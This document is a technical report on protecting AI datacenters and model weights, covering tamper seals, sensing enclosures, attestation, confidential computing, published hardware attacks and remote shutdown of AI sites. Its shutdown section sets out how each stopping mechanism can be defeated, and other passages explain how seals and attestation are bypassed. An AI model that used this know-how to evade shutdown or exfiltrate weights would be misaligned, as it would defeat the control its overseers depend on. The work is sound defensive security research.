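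*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines four terms. Tamper-resistant hardware makes an attack too expensive for some attackers, for example by encasing a circuit board in hard resin. Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that an attack has happened, but does not prevent it. Tamper-responsive hardware detects an attack and responds, usually by deleting keys. Tamper-proof hardware would be too expensive for any relevant attacker to defeat, and no product for AI servers is known to meet that standard.

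The protection a component needs depends on how quickly tampering can cause harm. If an implant leaks data for months, an inspector has time to find the broken seal. Someone who copies an encryption key may finish within minutes, and the owner can then use the broken seal only to identify which key to replace. Keys therefore need hardware that reacts to tampering, while tamper evidence may be enough for most boards and cables.

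| Option | What reveals an opening | Power needed | After a legitimate repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered seal | A broken or substituted seal | None | Fit a new seal |
| Locked, filmed rack | Door log and footage | Always | Close the door |
| Radio sensing | Radio waves inside the case travel differently | Always | Record a new reference |
| Enclosure with a fingerprint | The enclosure no longer yields the right key | Only in use | Usually replace the enclosure |
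| Sensor mesh | A damaged circuit, which triggers erasure | Always, so it has a battery | Replace the enclosure |

### Seals and filmed racks

A security seal is a numbered tag, wire loop or label that someone has to break to open a door or case. To defeat a seal, an attacker has to open it and then close or replace it without an inspector noticing. Tearing it off isn't enough, because the missing seal is evidence of tampering.

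The best-known tests come from Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) describes 393 attacks on 244 kinds of seal, from simple plastic to electronic. One practised person with low-tech tools could defeat every kind. The fastest attack on each took a median of 43 seconds and an average of 1.4 minutes, and the median cost of tools and supplies was $5. Each extra dollar in a seal's price added only about 0.3 seconds to the attack.

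The team put only 7% of the attacks through rigorous blind tests with the people who use or inspect the seals, and another 7% through informal ones. For about half, it demonstrated or explained the attack to users, who agreed it would work. For the remaining 34%, it relied on its own judgement. The team was also developing rival seals, and the results are now 20 years old, so the exact times are uncertain. An owner should still assume that an insider with a minute alone can get past an ordinary seal. In an earlier study aimed at computer systems, Johnston and Garcia's *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, the same laboratory defeated all 94 seals.

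Inspectors may be a bigger weakness than the seals. In a test reported in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010), 71 tamper-detection experts did no better than random guessing at spotting packaging that a college student had tampered with using simple methods. Training can help, since Johnston found simple and inexpensive countermeasures to 60% of the attacks, and most involved changes to how people install and inspect seals. Inspectors also need samples of defeated seals to practise on.

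An insider who can take a blank seal from the storeroom and edit the list of seal numbers can fit a new seal instead of defeating the old one. Blank seals should be kept in a safe under another team's control, and the list should be on a system that technicians can't change. Used seals need secure disposal too, because their parts can help a counterfeiter.

Rack locks and door sensors also record who opened what and when. Cameras add detail, but they may show only the technician's back, and the SL5 draft bans them in Red Zones.

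### Enclosures with a physical fingerprint

Opening a case can also change a physical property that is hard to restore, which makes the tampering detectable. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, put two antennas inside a metal case and measured how radio waves travelled between them. Anything that enters the case changes how the waves reflect. The system compares each measurement with a reference taken when the case was known to be intact, and raises an alarm if the difference is too large.

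In tests, a robot pushed medical needles through holes in the lid. In an empty box, the system detected needles 0.1 millimetres thick at a depth of 16 millimetres. In a running server, where fans and changing temperatures disturb the signal, it reliably detected needles 1 millimetre thick at a depth of 40 millimetres over 10 days. That is sensitive enough to detect someone opening the lid or adding a circuit board, but 10 days is a short trial for equipment that runs for years. The signal may also be too weak to protect some parts of a complex case.

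In a follow-up, *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) tested whether radio measurements could detect a 0.3-millimetre needle at 250 positions in a desktop computer. They set the alarm threshold so that no measurement of the intact computer crossed it. With 7 gigahertz of radio bandwidth, the system detected the needle at every position. With 20 megahertz, which would be easier to reconcile with radio regulations, it missed the needle at 77.2% of positions. A panel of switchable reflectors inside the case stayed at one setting throughout that test. When the researchers tried 50 random settings at the same frequency, the share missed ranged from 36% to 70%.

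A shielded rack might make the wider band acceptable, because little of the signal would escape. But the SL5 draft allows no wireless devices in Red Zones, so a company would need an exception to use radio sensing there.

Another approach derives a cryptographic key from the enclosure itself. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes a wrapping of fine electrodes whose capacitance, or ability to hold charge, varies slightly from one unit to the next. (A PUF, or physical unclonable function, is a fingerprint that comes from such manufacturing differences.) When the device starts, it measures these differences and turns them into a key that decrypts its other keys. Drilling through the wrapping changes the capacitance, so the device can no longer produce the right key. The protection works even if the device had no power during the attack, which makes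 it attractive for hardware in transit.

Heat and age also change the capacitance, so the device has to accept small differences. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* describes the trade-off between tolerating these differences and detecting attacks as a "dilemma". Once the device is running, the key is already in its memory, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest using the same electrodes as a live sensor after start-up and deleting the key if the sensor detects damage.

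### What FIPS 140-3 requires

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for devices that protect cryptographic keys. It grades their physical security from level 1 to level 4. Level 3 is the lowest level at which opening a cover or door must make the device erase its unprotected keys. A level 3 device also needs a strong case or hard coating that shows damage, and any seals must be individually identifiable, for instance by number. Level 4 requires an envelope around the whole device that detects cutting, drilling or dissolving from any direction and triggers erasure before the attacker reaches the keys. A level 4 device must also protect itself against abnormal temperatures and voltages and against deliberately induced faults.

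Staat and colleagues give examples of devices at levels 3 and 4 for physical security, both certified under the standard's predecessor, FIPS 140-2. Amazon's key management device, at level 3, has a hard metal case with a removable cover and a switch that triggers erasure. IBM's 4767 card, at level 4, has a mesh and sensors for voltage and temperature. A switch under the cover won't detect someone drilling through the side, although the hole should be visible later.

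A certificate covers only the device inside the tested boundary. A certified key card in an ordinary AI server protects the keys on the card but not the weights in the accelerators' memory. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires at least level 3 for the encryption devices on links between sites. It sets no level for the tamper protection of accelerators in Weight Enclaves and lets each company choose the mechanism.

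Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, counted only four Level 4 devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken these devices, though researchers did break an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available. They couldn't estimate the cost per device, which matters to an owner trying to protect thousands of them.

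### The proposal for sealed accelerators

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting each accelerator, or a group of them, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small extra processor. The processor would check what the accelerator does and sign statements that outsiders can verify. Tampering with the enclosure would erase the signing key and any other secrets.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to datacenter accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years, with results usable in one to three years. This would cost little compared with a campus, but the estimate covers only tamper-evident measures such as seals, locks and cameras. It excludes enclosures that respond to tampering and withstand a state attacker, which would be a separate project, and the extra processor, for which they allow another 10 to 40 person-years of design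 work.

An enclosure could also destroy the chip so that nobody can use it after removing the controls. Petrie and Aarne describe a capacitor that sends a damaging voltage through the chip, tiny fuses throughout the chip that permanently change its circuits, and a reactive coating that burns it. Only the capacitor looks easy to add to existing hardware. For an owner worried about stolen weights, erasing the keys is enough, and destroying the chip adds risk for little benefit.

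As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a working enclosure for a frontier accelerator. O'Gara and colleagues noted in 2025 that existing anti-tamper techniques had not been tested extensively on high-performance AI chips, and much of the research concerned smart cards and other low-power devices.

### Heat, cables and repairs

An Nvidia B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, all of which has to cross the security boundary. A barrier between the chip and its cooling plate would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the enclosure contains the cooling plate too, pipes have to pass through its wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping a closed loop of liquid inside and passing the heat to a second loop at the wall. For air cooling, they suggest metal foam that lets air through but blocks a straight path for a probe.

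The cables create a similar problem, because an enclosure around a single chip leaves its fast links to other accelerators exposed. The chip then has to encrypt everything it sends. For Nvidia's H100, Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all NVLink traffic would take roughly 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting all memory traffic would take 11%. An enclosure around the whole rack avoids much of this encryption, because most of the NVLink cables stay inside.

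But a larger enclosure contains more parts that can fail. Suppose 5% of accelerators need hands-on repair each year, independently of one another. A sealed tray of four then has an 81% chance of needing no repairs that year, while a sealed rack of 72 has a 2.5% chance. The owner could include spares and leave broken accelerators in place. If the work needs only 64 of the 72, the rack has about a 99% chance of lasting the year without being opened for repair, but buying an eighth more hardware than the work needs is expensive. Larger enclosures also give an attacker more accelerators for each successful break-in.

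### Fourteen openings a day

At the same assumed repair rate of 5% a year, a site with 100,000 accelerators needs 5,000 repairs a year, or about 14 a day. Each repair gives a technician a legitimate reason to break a seal, and therefore a chance to hide tampering. A corrupt technician who handles one repair in 20 gets about 250 such chances a year.

Published data suggests the true number could be higher. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from faulty GPU memory during 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100s. If each interruption required a separate repair, about 9% of GPUs would need one each year, or 25 openings a day at a site with 100,000 GPUs. Some of the GPUs probably needed only a restart, but the 220 faults leave out broken cables and switches, which also bring technicians to the rack.

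A repair procedure has to make an authorised opening easy to distinguish from an unauthorised one afterwards:

1. The monitoring system reports the fault and opens a work order that names the tray, its serial number and its seal. A second person confirms the fault from the logs, so that a technician can't invent a reason to open a chosen server.
2. Administrators move the work to other machines. Two people then approve a service command that erases the tray's keys and cuts its power. The tray should erase its keys whenever it opens, because a service mode that merely silences the sensors would be the best tool a thief could have.
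3. At the rack, the pair compare the seal with its installation record before they touch it. If it looks wrong, they stop and call the security team.
4. They cut the seal, put the pieces in a numbered bag and replace the whole tray. This keeps the rack open for minutes, and specialists can repair the faulty tray on a bench in the Red Zone.
5. The replacement comes from sealed stock that has passed inspection. The pair check its serial number against the work order.
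6. Someone who took no part in the repair compares the inside of the rack with reference pictures, looking for extra parts or cables. That person then fits a new seal and records its number.
7. The system takes a new reference measurement if the enclosure has sensors. The tray gets new keys only after it passes attestation, the signed check of its identity and software that the next section explains.
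8. A separate team later reopens a random sample of repaired trays.

If that team reopens one in five, an insider who has altered ten trays has an 89% chance of having at least one of them selected. The procedure takes three people an hour per repair, which comes to 42 hours of staff time a day for 14 repairs. An owner who can't spare that much staff time could use the full procedure for Weight Enclaves and the machines that handle keys, and a shorter one elsewhere.

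### Checking a sample of racks

Opening every rack for inspection would interrupt the site's work and create more chances to tamper, so inspectors can check a random sample instead. Suppose someone has altered 10 of 1,000 racks and inspectors check 100. The chance that they miss all ten is 900/1,000 × 899/999 × ... × 891/991, or about 35%, which leaves a 65% chance of selecting at least one altered rack. To reach 95%, they need to check about 260.

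| Altered racks out of 1,000 | Chance that 100 checks include one | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 950 |
| 10 | 65% | 258 |
| 50 | 99.6% | 57 |

Inspecting a random sample of machines is a good way to find widespread tampering, such as an attempt to disable a control across the whole site, but it is likely to miss a single implant, which may be all a spy needs. The owner should therefore inspect every machine that handles cryptographic keys and a random sample of the rest.

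The table's figures apply only if inspectors recognise every altered rack they see. If they recognise only half, the 65% falls to about 40%. Given how the experts did with the tampered packages, the owner should measure the inspectors' recognition rate by secretly altering a few racks and counting how many they report.

Repeating the sample helps if the alterations stay in place. Three separate random samples of 100 racks would together have a 96% chance of including at least one of ten altered racks. Nobody who works on the racks should choose the sample or learn of it in advance, because an insider could then remove the implant before the inspection.

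### Inspection on arrival

Hardware can also arrive already altered. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe the NSA intercepting equipment in transit and adding backdoors. Thiergart and colleagues call for physical inspection of critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. NIST's guidance lists warning signs that should prompt an inspection, including changes in packaging, specifications or the factory's location.

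X-rays can reveal an extra chip or a rerouted connection if the inspector has a known-good board for comparison. The reference board should come through a different delivery route, since someone who can alter a shipment might alter the reference too. X-rays won't find malicious firmware, and they probably won't find a small change inside a chip, because hidden circuits are harder to find in more complex chips, as O'Gara and colleagues note.

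The SL5 draft also requires companies to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. Testers check that each accelerator can block the server's access to its memory, produces valid attestations and rejects unsigned firmware. If 1% of a large shipment is altered, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one altered unit. But an attacker who knows which board will go into the key server needs to alter only that one. The owner can make this harder by assigning boards to machines at random after delivery.

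Counterfeiting is usually commercial fraud, but a relabelled or worn-out part can fail early or lack a security feature. The draft proposes buying from approved suppliers and manufacturers, and NIST requires companies to report the fakes they find. The inspection rules should also cover spare parts, because a replacement fan controller bought in a hurry may get less scrutiny than a new rack.

### False alarms and sabotage by erasure

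A small false-alarm rate becomes a daily problem at this scale. If each of 100,000 enclosures gave one false alarm a century, the site would have 1,000 a year, or almost three a day. For the whole site to have only one a month, each enclosure would have to average more than 8,000 years between false alarms. A test lasting a few weeks can't demonstrate that. An alarm that erases one accelerator's keys can also interrupt a training job that uses thousands of others.

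Making the sensors less sensitive reduces false alarms but helps the attacker. So does requiring two different sensors to agree, because the attacker then has to fool only one of them. Petrie and Aarne prefer several sensors that can each trigger the response. This is sensible when the response erases a replaceable key, but much less so when it destroys the chip.

A saboteur could trigger the tamper response on purpose. Stopping the cooling could set off every temperature sensor in a hall without anyone touching a rack. A power cut that outlasts the backup batteries could also trigger the response, since Staat and colleagues say their system must treat even a temporary loss of power as tampering. If the response destroyed the chips, an attack on one hall of 12,500 accelerators, at an assumed $30,000 each, would cost $375 million.

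For a datacenter, the response to tampering should therefore erase keys and leave the hardware intact. The owner can keep backup keys and checkpoints at another secure site and require two people to restore them. Restored keys should go only to machines that have passed inspection, because a saboteur might set off the alarms in a whole hall to hide one real break-in. Recovery would then take hours or days, and the owner should rehearse it. Erasure should not slow down when many alarms sound at once, since a thief could set off alarms on other machines first and use the delay to steal keys from the target.

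An insider can also try to block the alarm signal. Johnston and Warner suggest that the device regularly send a short "All OK" message that only its owner can predict, so that the owner can treat a missing message as an alarm. Network faults will also interrupt these messages, so when one is missed, the system should stop sending that machine sensitive work and call an inspector. Only the enclosure's own sensors should trigger erasure of the keys, because otherwise anyone who could unplug a network cable could erase a rack's keys.

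## Checking chips by cryptographic attestation

Seals and X-rays can show that someone has opened a server or added a part, but not which firmware it is running. An administrator may be able to replace the firmware over the management network without touching the case. Attestation checks the software by having the chip sign a statement of its identity and the software it started with. Another computer checks the statement before sending the chip anything secret.

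### How a chip proves what it is running

Attestation relies on digital signatures. A private key creates the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it but can't work out the private key. The component that holds the private key and starts the chain of checks is called the hardware root of trust, because the other checks depend on it and nothing checks it.

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, and Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describe most of the process for Nvidia's accelerators:

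1. At the factory, Nvidia fuses a private signing key into the chip, where software and firmware can't read it. A certificate from Nvidia vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the accelerator starts, it loads only firmware that carries Nvidia's signature. The hardware then blocks changes to that firmware until the next reset.
3. The chip measures the firmware by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the firmware changes.
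4. A verifier on another machine sends a fresh random number. The chip signs a report containing that number, its measurements and its settings, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
5. The server's main processor (CPU) supplies a similar report about itself and the software it has loaded.
6. The verifier checks the signatures and certificates and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.
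7. If everything matches, a key server releases the key that decrypts the model weights.

Servers often combine the measurements of their start-up software into one running record. Before each program starts, the server calculates

new record = H(old record ‖ H(program)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. A malicious program can't erase its own measurement, because the server has recorded it before the program runs. To get back to the approved record, the program would have to find an input with exactly the right hash, which takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts for a 256-bit hash.

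Nvidia offers a remote verification service, but a Weight Enclave can't use it because the SL5 draft bans external connections. The owner therefore needs a verifier inside the protected network, and staff have to bring in new approved values and lists of revoked certificates by a controlled route.

### When a check fails

If a start-up program lacks a valid signature, Nertney and Mandakolathur explain, the server either stops starting up or continues without the affected driver. If the server starts but fails the remote check, the key server withholds the decryption key. The accelerator still has power, but it has no readable weights. (A chip could also refuse to run at all without approval, an idea that belongs with the shutdown controls described later.)

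Most failed checks will probably have innocent causes, such as a replacement board with last month's firmware. If a site checks 100,000 accelerators once a day and 0.1% fail for innocent reasons, staff have 100 failures a day to explain. Someone will be tempted to clear the backlog by adding the unknown measurements to the approved list, which would also approve any firmware an insider had altered. Changing the list should require two approvals, one from a team that isn't responsible for keeping the servers busy. Staff should also copy a failed machine's firmware before reinstalling the firmware, or they will destroy the evidence.

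Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, while Thiergart and colleagues call for continuous verification, with logs that show any tampering. Checking 100,000 accelerators every hour would add little load, about 28 reports a second. Repeated checks can catch a machine that someone has swapped or restarted with different software. They are less useful against an attacker who exploits a flaw in a running program, because the measurements still describe the program as it was when it loaded. Guo and Tomlinson also cite research in which attackers corrupted a GPU's memory and made a model much less accurate. Such an attack can leave every measured program unchanged.

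### Hiding the weights from administrators

Chip makers call encrypted computation "confidential computing". The accelerator receives encrypted weights, decrypts them inside its own package, does the arithmetic on the decrypted numbers and encrypts whatever it sends out.

On Hopper and Blackwell, Nvidia's accelerator generations from 2022 and 2024, this requires a CPU with a protected mode, Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. The CPU runs a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory is encrypted and inaccessible to the administrator of the physical server. The virtual machine and the accelerator agree on a temporary key and exchange data through a shared area of memory. An administrator can read that area but sees only encrypted data. Each message also carries a code that reveals any change, and both sides count messages so that an old one won't be accepted again.

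The protection also restricts the management controller. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the accelerator blocks the controller from customers' data and leaves it only basic health readings. Someone with a stolen management password therefore couldn't use the controller to read weights from the accelerator. They could still switch off the server, which Nvidia puts outside the scope of the protection.

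Nvidia also provides a developer mode that encrypts data but leaves performance counters accessible, and these can reveal information about the workload. The signed report shows which mode is on, so the verifier should reject developer mode on any machine that handles real weights.

The slowdown seems small for running models. Nvidia measured up to 98% of normal performance on Blackwell, but this is the vendor's best case, and small units of work slow down more. The tests don't cover training, so an owner would need to measure the slowdown on its own training jobs.

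Different products shut out different administrators. Nvidia's Confidential Bare Metal is for AI developers that rent whole servers. The Chinese news site Sina (2026) reports that Nvidia launched it on 21 October 2026. Nvidia's documentation lists the tenant's administrators as trusted, but not the owner of the infrastructure. At Abilene, such a product could keep Oracle's and Crusoe's staff away from the weights, but a corrupt administrator at OpenAI would still have access. A confidential virtual machine also shuts out the administrator of the physical server, but not the people who build the virtual machine and approve its measurements.

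The SL5 draft limits what these trusted people can do by banning interactive coding in Weight Enclaves and requiring all code that runs there to be tested and signed, including the small programs that carry out each calculation on an accelerator. Even approved programs can leak weights if someone runs them in a harmful order. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having firmware enforce an approved sequence, or merging the programs into larger ones that are tested as a whole. They leave open whether either approach is practical for training and research.

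### How current products compare with the SL5 draft

According to the draft, Blackwell depends on the CPU to isolate its memory, and Nvidia's white paper confirms this by listing a CPU with TDX or SEV as a requirement. The draft finds that Blackwell's code checks also depend on the CPU. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design the draft cites, does not need to trust the CPU, so an accelerator whose security does not depend on the CPU looks achievable.

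The draft's claim that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks is slightly too broad. Nertney and Mandakolathur include "basic physical attacks" and exclude only "sophisticated" ones. One of their stated goals is to stop equipment attached to the server's data connections, including those to its main memory, from leaking data or code. Researchers defeated that protection for main memory within three months of the paper's August 2025 edition, as the next part explains.

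Nvidia has since moved from protecting a few accelerators to protecting a rack:

| Generation | Largest protected group | NVLink traffic between accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 8 accelerators | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell | 8 accelerators | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 accelerators and 36 CPUs | Encrypted |

A frontier model may not fit on eight accelerators. On Blackwell, the owner would then have to connect several protected groups and encrypt the traffic between them separately. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* presents the whole Vera Rubin rack as one security domain. Nvidia announced the rack in January 2026, and CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that partners would begin offering it in the second half of the year.

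Vera Rubin addresses part of the draft's criticism, but the rack's security domain still includes the CPUs. Encrypting every connection also doesn't show that the rack can withstand someone with tools and time. Before buying, an owner should ask Nvidia in writing whether an accelerator can deny a compromised CPU access, and which physical attacks the design is meant to stop.

### Attacks by people with physical access

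In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on the protected modes of Intel and AMD processors. KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and, with the company Synkhronix, TEE.fail. All three required physical access to the server and control of its software, which a technician and an administrator working together could have.

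| Attack | Protected modes affected | Guarantees that failed | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Secrecy of protected memory on Intel; attestation on AMD | About $50 |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Secrecy of the attestation key | About $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Secrecy of attestation keys and other protected data | Under $1,000 |

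SGX is an older Intel mode that protects individual programs, and SEV-SNP is the stronger version of AMD's SEV. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory. TEE.fail is the most relevant to a new AI datacenter because it works on DDR5 and affects the modes that Nvidia's protection depends on.

An attacker with a stolen attestation key can sign a false report that the verifier accepts as genuine. TEE.fail shows that this also undermines Nvidia's encrypted computation, because the attacker can make an unprotected machine appear protected without breaking the accelerator itself. This is good evidence for the draft's objection to depending on the CPU. A key server that trusted the false report would send the decryption key to the attacker.

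Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix for TEE.fail. Nvidia suggested physical security to reduce the risk. These answers are consistent with the vendors' threat models, but they leave the building's owner responsible for preventing such attacks. A fix may also fail against later attacks. AMD issued a firmware update after BadRAM, a 2024 attack that used about $10 of equipment, but Battering RAM bypassed the update.

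The researchers had expertise, their own machine and no guard watching, so the low prices don't mean that anyone could do this at a guarded site. But the equipment is too cheap for its price to deter an insider, and RAND's OC5 attackers could afford far better tools. Owners should therefore assume that a skilled person with unsupervised access to a server can eventually obtain its attestation key.

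### Combining attestation with physical protection

A site needs both attestation, which detects software changes that a guard can't see, and physical protection, which keeps people away from the keys that make attestation trustworthy. Some insider acts still get past these measures.

| What the insider does | Attestation and encrypted computation | Physical protection |
|---|---|---|
| Installs altered firmware remotely | Withholds the decryption key | Doesn't help |
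| Uses host administrator rights to read memory | Blocks access if the product excludes that administrator | Doesn't help |
| Attaches equipment to the server | May fail, and the signed report may still look normal | Escorts, seals and tamper sensors can stop or reveal it |
| Misuses an approved program to copy weights | Doesn't help | Exit searches and bandwidth limits can catch the copy |

A broken seal should count as a failed attestation, even if the chip's next report is valid. Unlike the keys that encrypt the weights, a key that the manufacturer fused into the chip can't be replaced, so if someone may have extracted it, the owner should permanently remove that chip from the trusted list. This applies to the server's CPU as well as its accelerators. Enclosures that erase keys help only if they also protect the fused ones, for instance by destroying a second key that the chip needs before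 it can sign.

The verifier should accept only chips on the site's own list. If it accepts every genuine chip from the manufacturer, an attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and use that key to sign false reports. With a site list, the attacker needs the key of a machine that belongs to the site. The attacker could still extract that key before the machine is delivered, and later reports would not show that it had been copied, so the list should include only machines with a documented route from the factory.

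The most sensitive machine is often the one that releases the decryption keys. It should be inside a device that meets FIPS 140-3 level 3 or above, in a locked rack that takes two people to open. It should release each model's key only to the machines scheduled to run that model, and it can also limit how many copies of a key it releases per hour. If a false attestation report gets through, the attacker gets one model's key instead of all of them, and an unexpected request may alert staff.

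Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists other problems that one version of the company's encrypted computation does not address, including flaws in the application and insecure networks and storage outside the protected area. For example, a flawed program that writes model weights to a log will still do so after passing attestation.

### Trust in the manufacturer

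Every check described here assumes that the manufacturer is honest and has kept its keys secret. Nvidia holds the key that signs firmware and the key that certifies its chips, and it publishes the approved measurements. Someone with the firmware key could sign malicious firmware that every accelerator would accept, and someone with the certification key could make a fake chip look genuine.

Manufacturers have lost signing keys. In 2022 hackers stole two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, and criminals used them to sign Windows malware. Those certificates didn't control accelerator firmware, but the theft shows that Nvidia is a target. In 2023 a ransomware group published keys stolen from the computer maker MSI, including some for Intel's Boot Guard, a hardware-based check that runs when a computer starts. MSI couldn't simply replace these keys in computers it had already sold.

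A manufacturer might also act against its customers because of a corrupt employee or a government order. The SL5 draft warns that anyone who can alter a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses all other security. It therefore calls for anti-tamper measures in design and production. A datacenter owner can demand these measures in a contract but can hardly check that the manufacturer has followed them.

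Independent researchers can't check much either. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together Nvidia's design from incomplete public information. Only one component, a driver module, was open source, and the researchers could only speculate about some of the parts they couldn't test. They reported the security problems they found to Nvidia. Publishing more of the firmware would help, but customers would still need a way to confirm that the chip runs the published code.

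Changing suppliers helps little because, as O'Gara and colleagues note, a few companies dominate chip design and production. Nvidia makes both the CPU and the accelerator in Vera Rubin, and even buying them from different makers doesn't solve the problem, since the accelerator has access to the decrypted weights and could leak them by itself.

Owners can still reduce the damage a bad update could do. They can approve each firmware version by its hash, after testing it on machines without valuable weights, rather than automatically installing anything with a valid signature. They can also compare the hash with the one other customers received, which would expose a version made for a single target. None of this is reliable against malicious firmware that falsifies its own measurements, or against a backdoor in the silicon. The bandwidth limit is important in those cases because it doesn't depend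 on anything the accelerator reports.

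## Shutting a site down remotely

Attestation can keep a decryption key from a suspicious machine, but it doesn't stop a machine that already has the weights in memory. To stop that machine, someone has to end its job, disconnect it or cut its power, and the person authorized to order this may be in another state.

Shutting down a datacenter may be easy for someone in control of the building but hard for officials outside it. In the Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, says that stopping one building or datacenter "could be trivially easy", for instance by pulling a plug or blocking its internet access. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) considers what officials can do from outside if the operator can't or won't help, and concludes that US officials could not quickly and lawfully cut the power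 to an out-of-control AI system. An owner who installs a remote switch in advance gives people off site some of the control that the building's operator has.

### The parts of a shutdown system

A working remote shutdown needs much more than a switch:

1. a trigger, such as an alarm or a phone call, that tells someone a stop may be necessary
2. a decision by a person who is on duty and has the authority to make it
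3. an authenticated command, so that equipment at the site can reject a forged order
4. a path to the site that still works in the emergency
5. a device or program that carries out the command
6. proof that the computation has stopped
7. a safe restart, which happens only when someone orders it

A failure in any one part can prevent the shutdown. If each part worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole system would work only about 70% of the time.

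The restart is easy to overlook. Many servers can switch themselves on when power returns, and the job scheduler may then resume work from the latest checkpoint. Unless staff have changed both settings, closing the breaker again could restart the job that the shutdown was meant to stop.

### Where to cut

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) notes that a shutdown can range from disconnecting one chip to disconnecting a whole datacenter, and suggests looking for the least disruptive action that will halt the incident. The speeds in the table are rough engineering estimates, not measurements from an AI site.

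| Action | Speed | Smallest target | What keeps running | Who on site could trigger it | Who on site could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop jobs through the scheduler | Seconds to minutes | One job | Servers, storage and programs started outside the scheduler | Scheduler administrators | The same administrators |
| Cut the external network | Seconds | One connection | All computation inside the site | Network engineers, or anyone who can reach the cables | Anyone with a hidden modem or a second line |
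| Power off servers through the management network | Minutes | One server | Management controllers, and often storage and switches | Management administrators | Anyone who can unplug that network or alter firmware |
| Open electrical breakers | Under a second | A rack or row | Equipment with another feed or its own battery | Anyone in the electrical room | An electrician who has wired around the breaker |

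Stopping jobs is the least disruptive option, because each job can save a checkpoint first and other work continues. It also relies entirely on software. An administrator who wants to keep a job running can start it outside the scheduler, where a stop command won't reach it.

Cutting the external network stops a model from attacking outside systems or sending out its weights. A training run inside the building can carry on, so responding to a false alarm this way disrupts less work than cutting the power would. But the cut must not include the line that carries shutdown orders, or people off site can't send any more of them.

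Powering off servers through the management network takes longer at a large site. At four accelerators to a server, one of Abilene's 50,000-accelerator buildings has 12,500 management controllers. A tool that contacts 500 controllers at a time and takes ten seconds per batch would finish in a little over four minutes. If 0.5% of the controllers didn't respond, about 60 servers with roughly 250 accelerators would still be on, which is probably enough to run a frontier model. The tool therefore has to list every server that doesn't respond. It also has to leave its own server and the switches that carry its commands on until last.

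Breakers can cut power to servers regardless of what software they are running. But servers often have two power supplies on separate circuits, so opening one breaker may not shut down any servers.

In most emergencies, it makes sense to cut the external network first, then stop the jobs, then power off the servers, and finally open the breakers for anything still running. Each step needs a time limit. For example, a job still running five minutes after the stop command should lose power. If the administrators are under suspicion, the shutdown should start with the breakers, because the administrators control the systems that carry out the earlier steps.

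### Batteries, generators and emergency buttons

Cutting the grid supply may not stop a datacenter, because batteries take over almost instantly and generators usually start within about 15 seconds. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept datacenters running after they lost their grid connection. They place grid disconnection last in a series of six escalating responses because it is the costliest and least precise.

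Batteries can also last longer than their rating suggests. A set that supports a full hall for five minutes would support a tenth of the load for about 50 minutes, so a few servers that stay on after the earlier steps could run much longer than the designer expected. Generators can run as long as they have fuel, and Abilene's gas turbines don't depend on a tank. The shutdown breakers therefore must be between the racks and every source of power, including the batteries and generators. Some racks contain their own batteries, which need a separate off command.

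Many computer rooms already have a local version of this switch, the emergency power-off button. Rooms wired under the US National Electrical Code's optional rules for computer rooms must have a way to disconnect the computers, their dedicated cooling and their batteries in an emergency. Owners of large datacenters often avoid these rules, partly because one accidental press can shut down a whole hall.

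A remote shutdown can use the same kind of circuit. A receiver in the electrical room would operate the breakers just as the button does, over dedicated wires that electricians know how to inspect. The button also cuts the cooling in a fire, but a security shutdown should leave the pumps running until the equipment has cooled.

Safety standards for factory machinery distinguish between cutting power immediately and bringing a machine to a controlled stop before cutting its power. In a datacenter, a controlled stop could give jobs two minutes to save a checkpoint. That is reasonable for a cooling fault, but it also gives a hostile job two more minutes to run.

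### Why the command path must be separate

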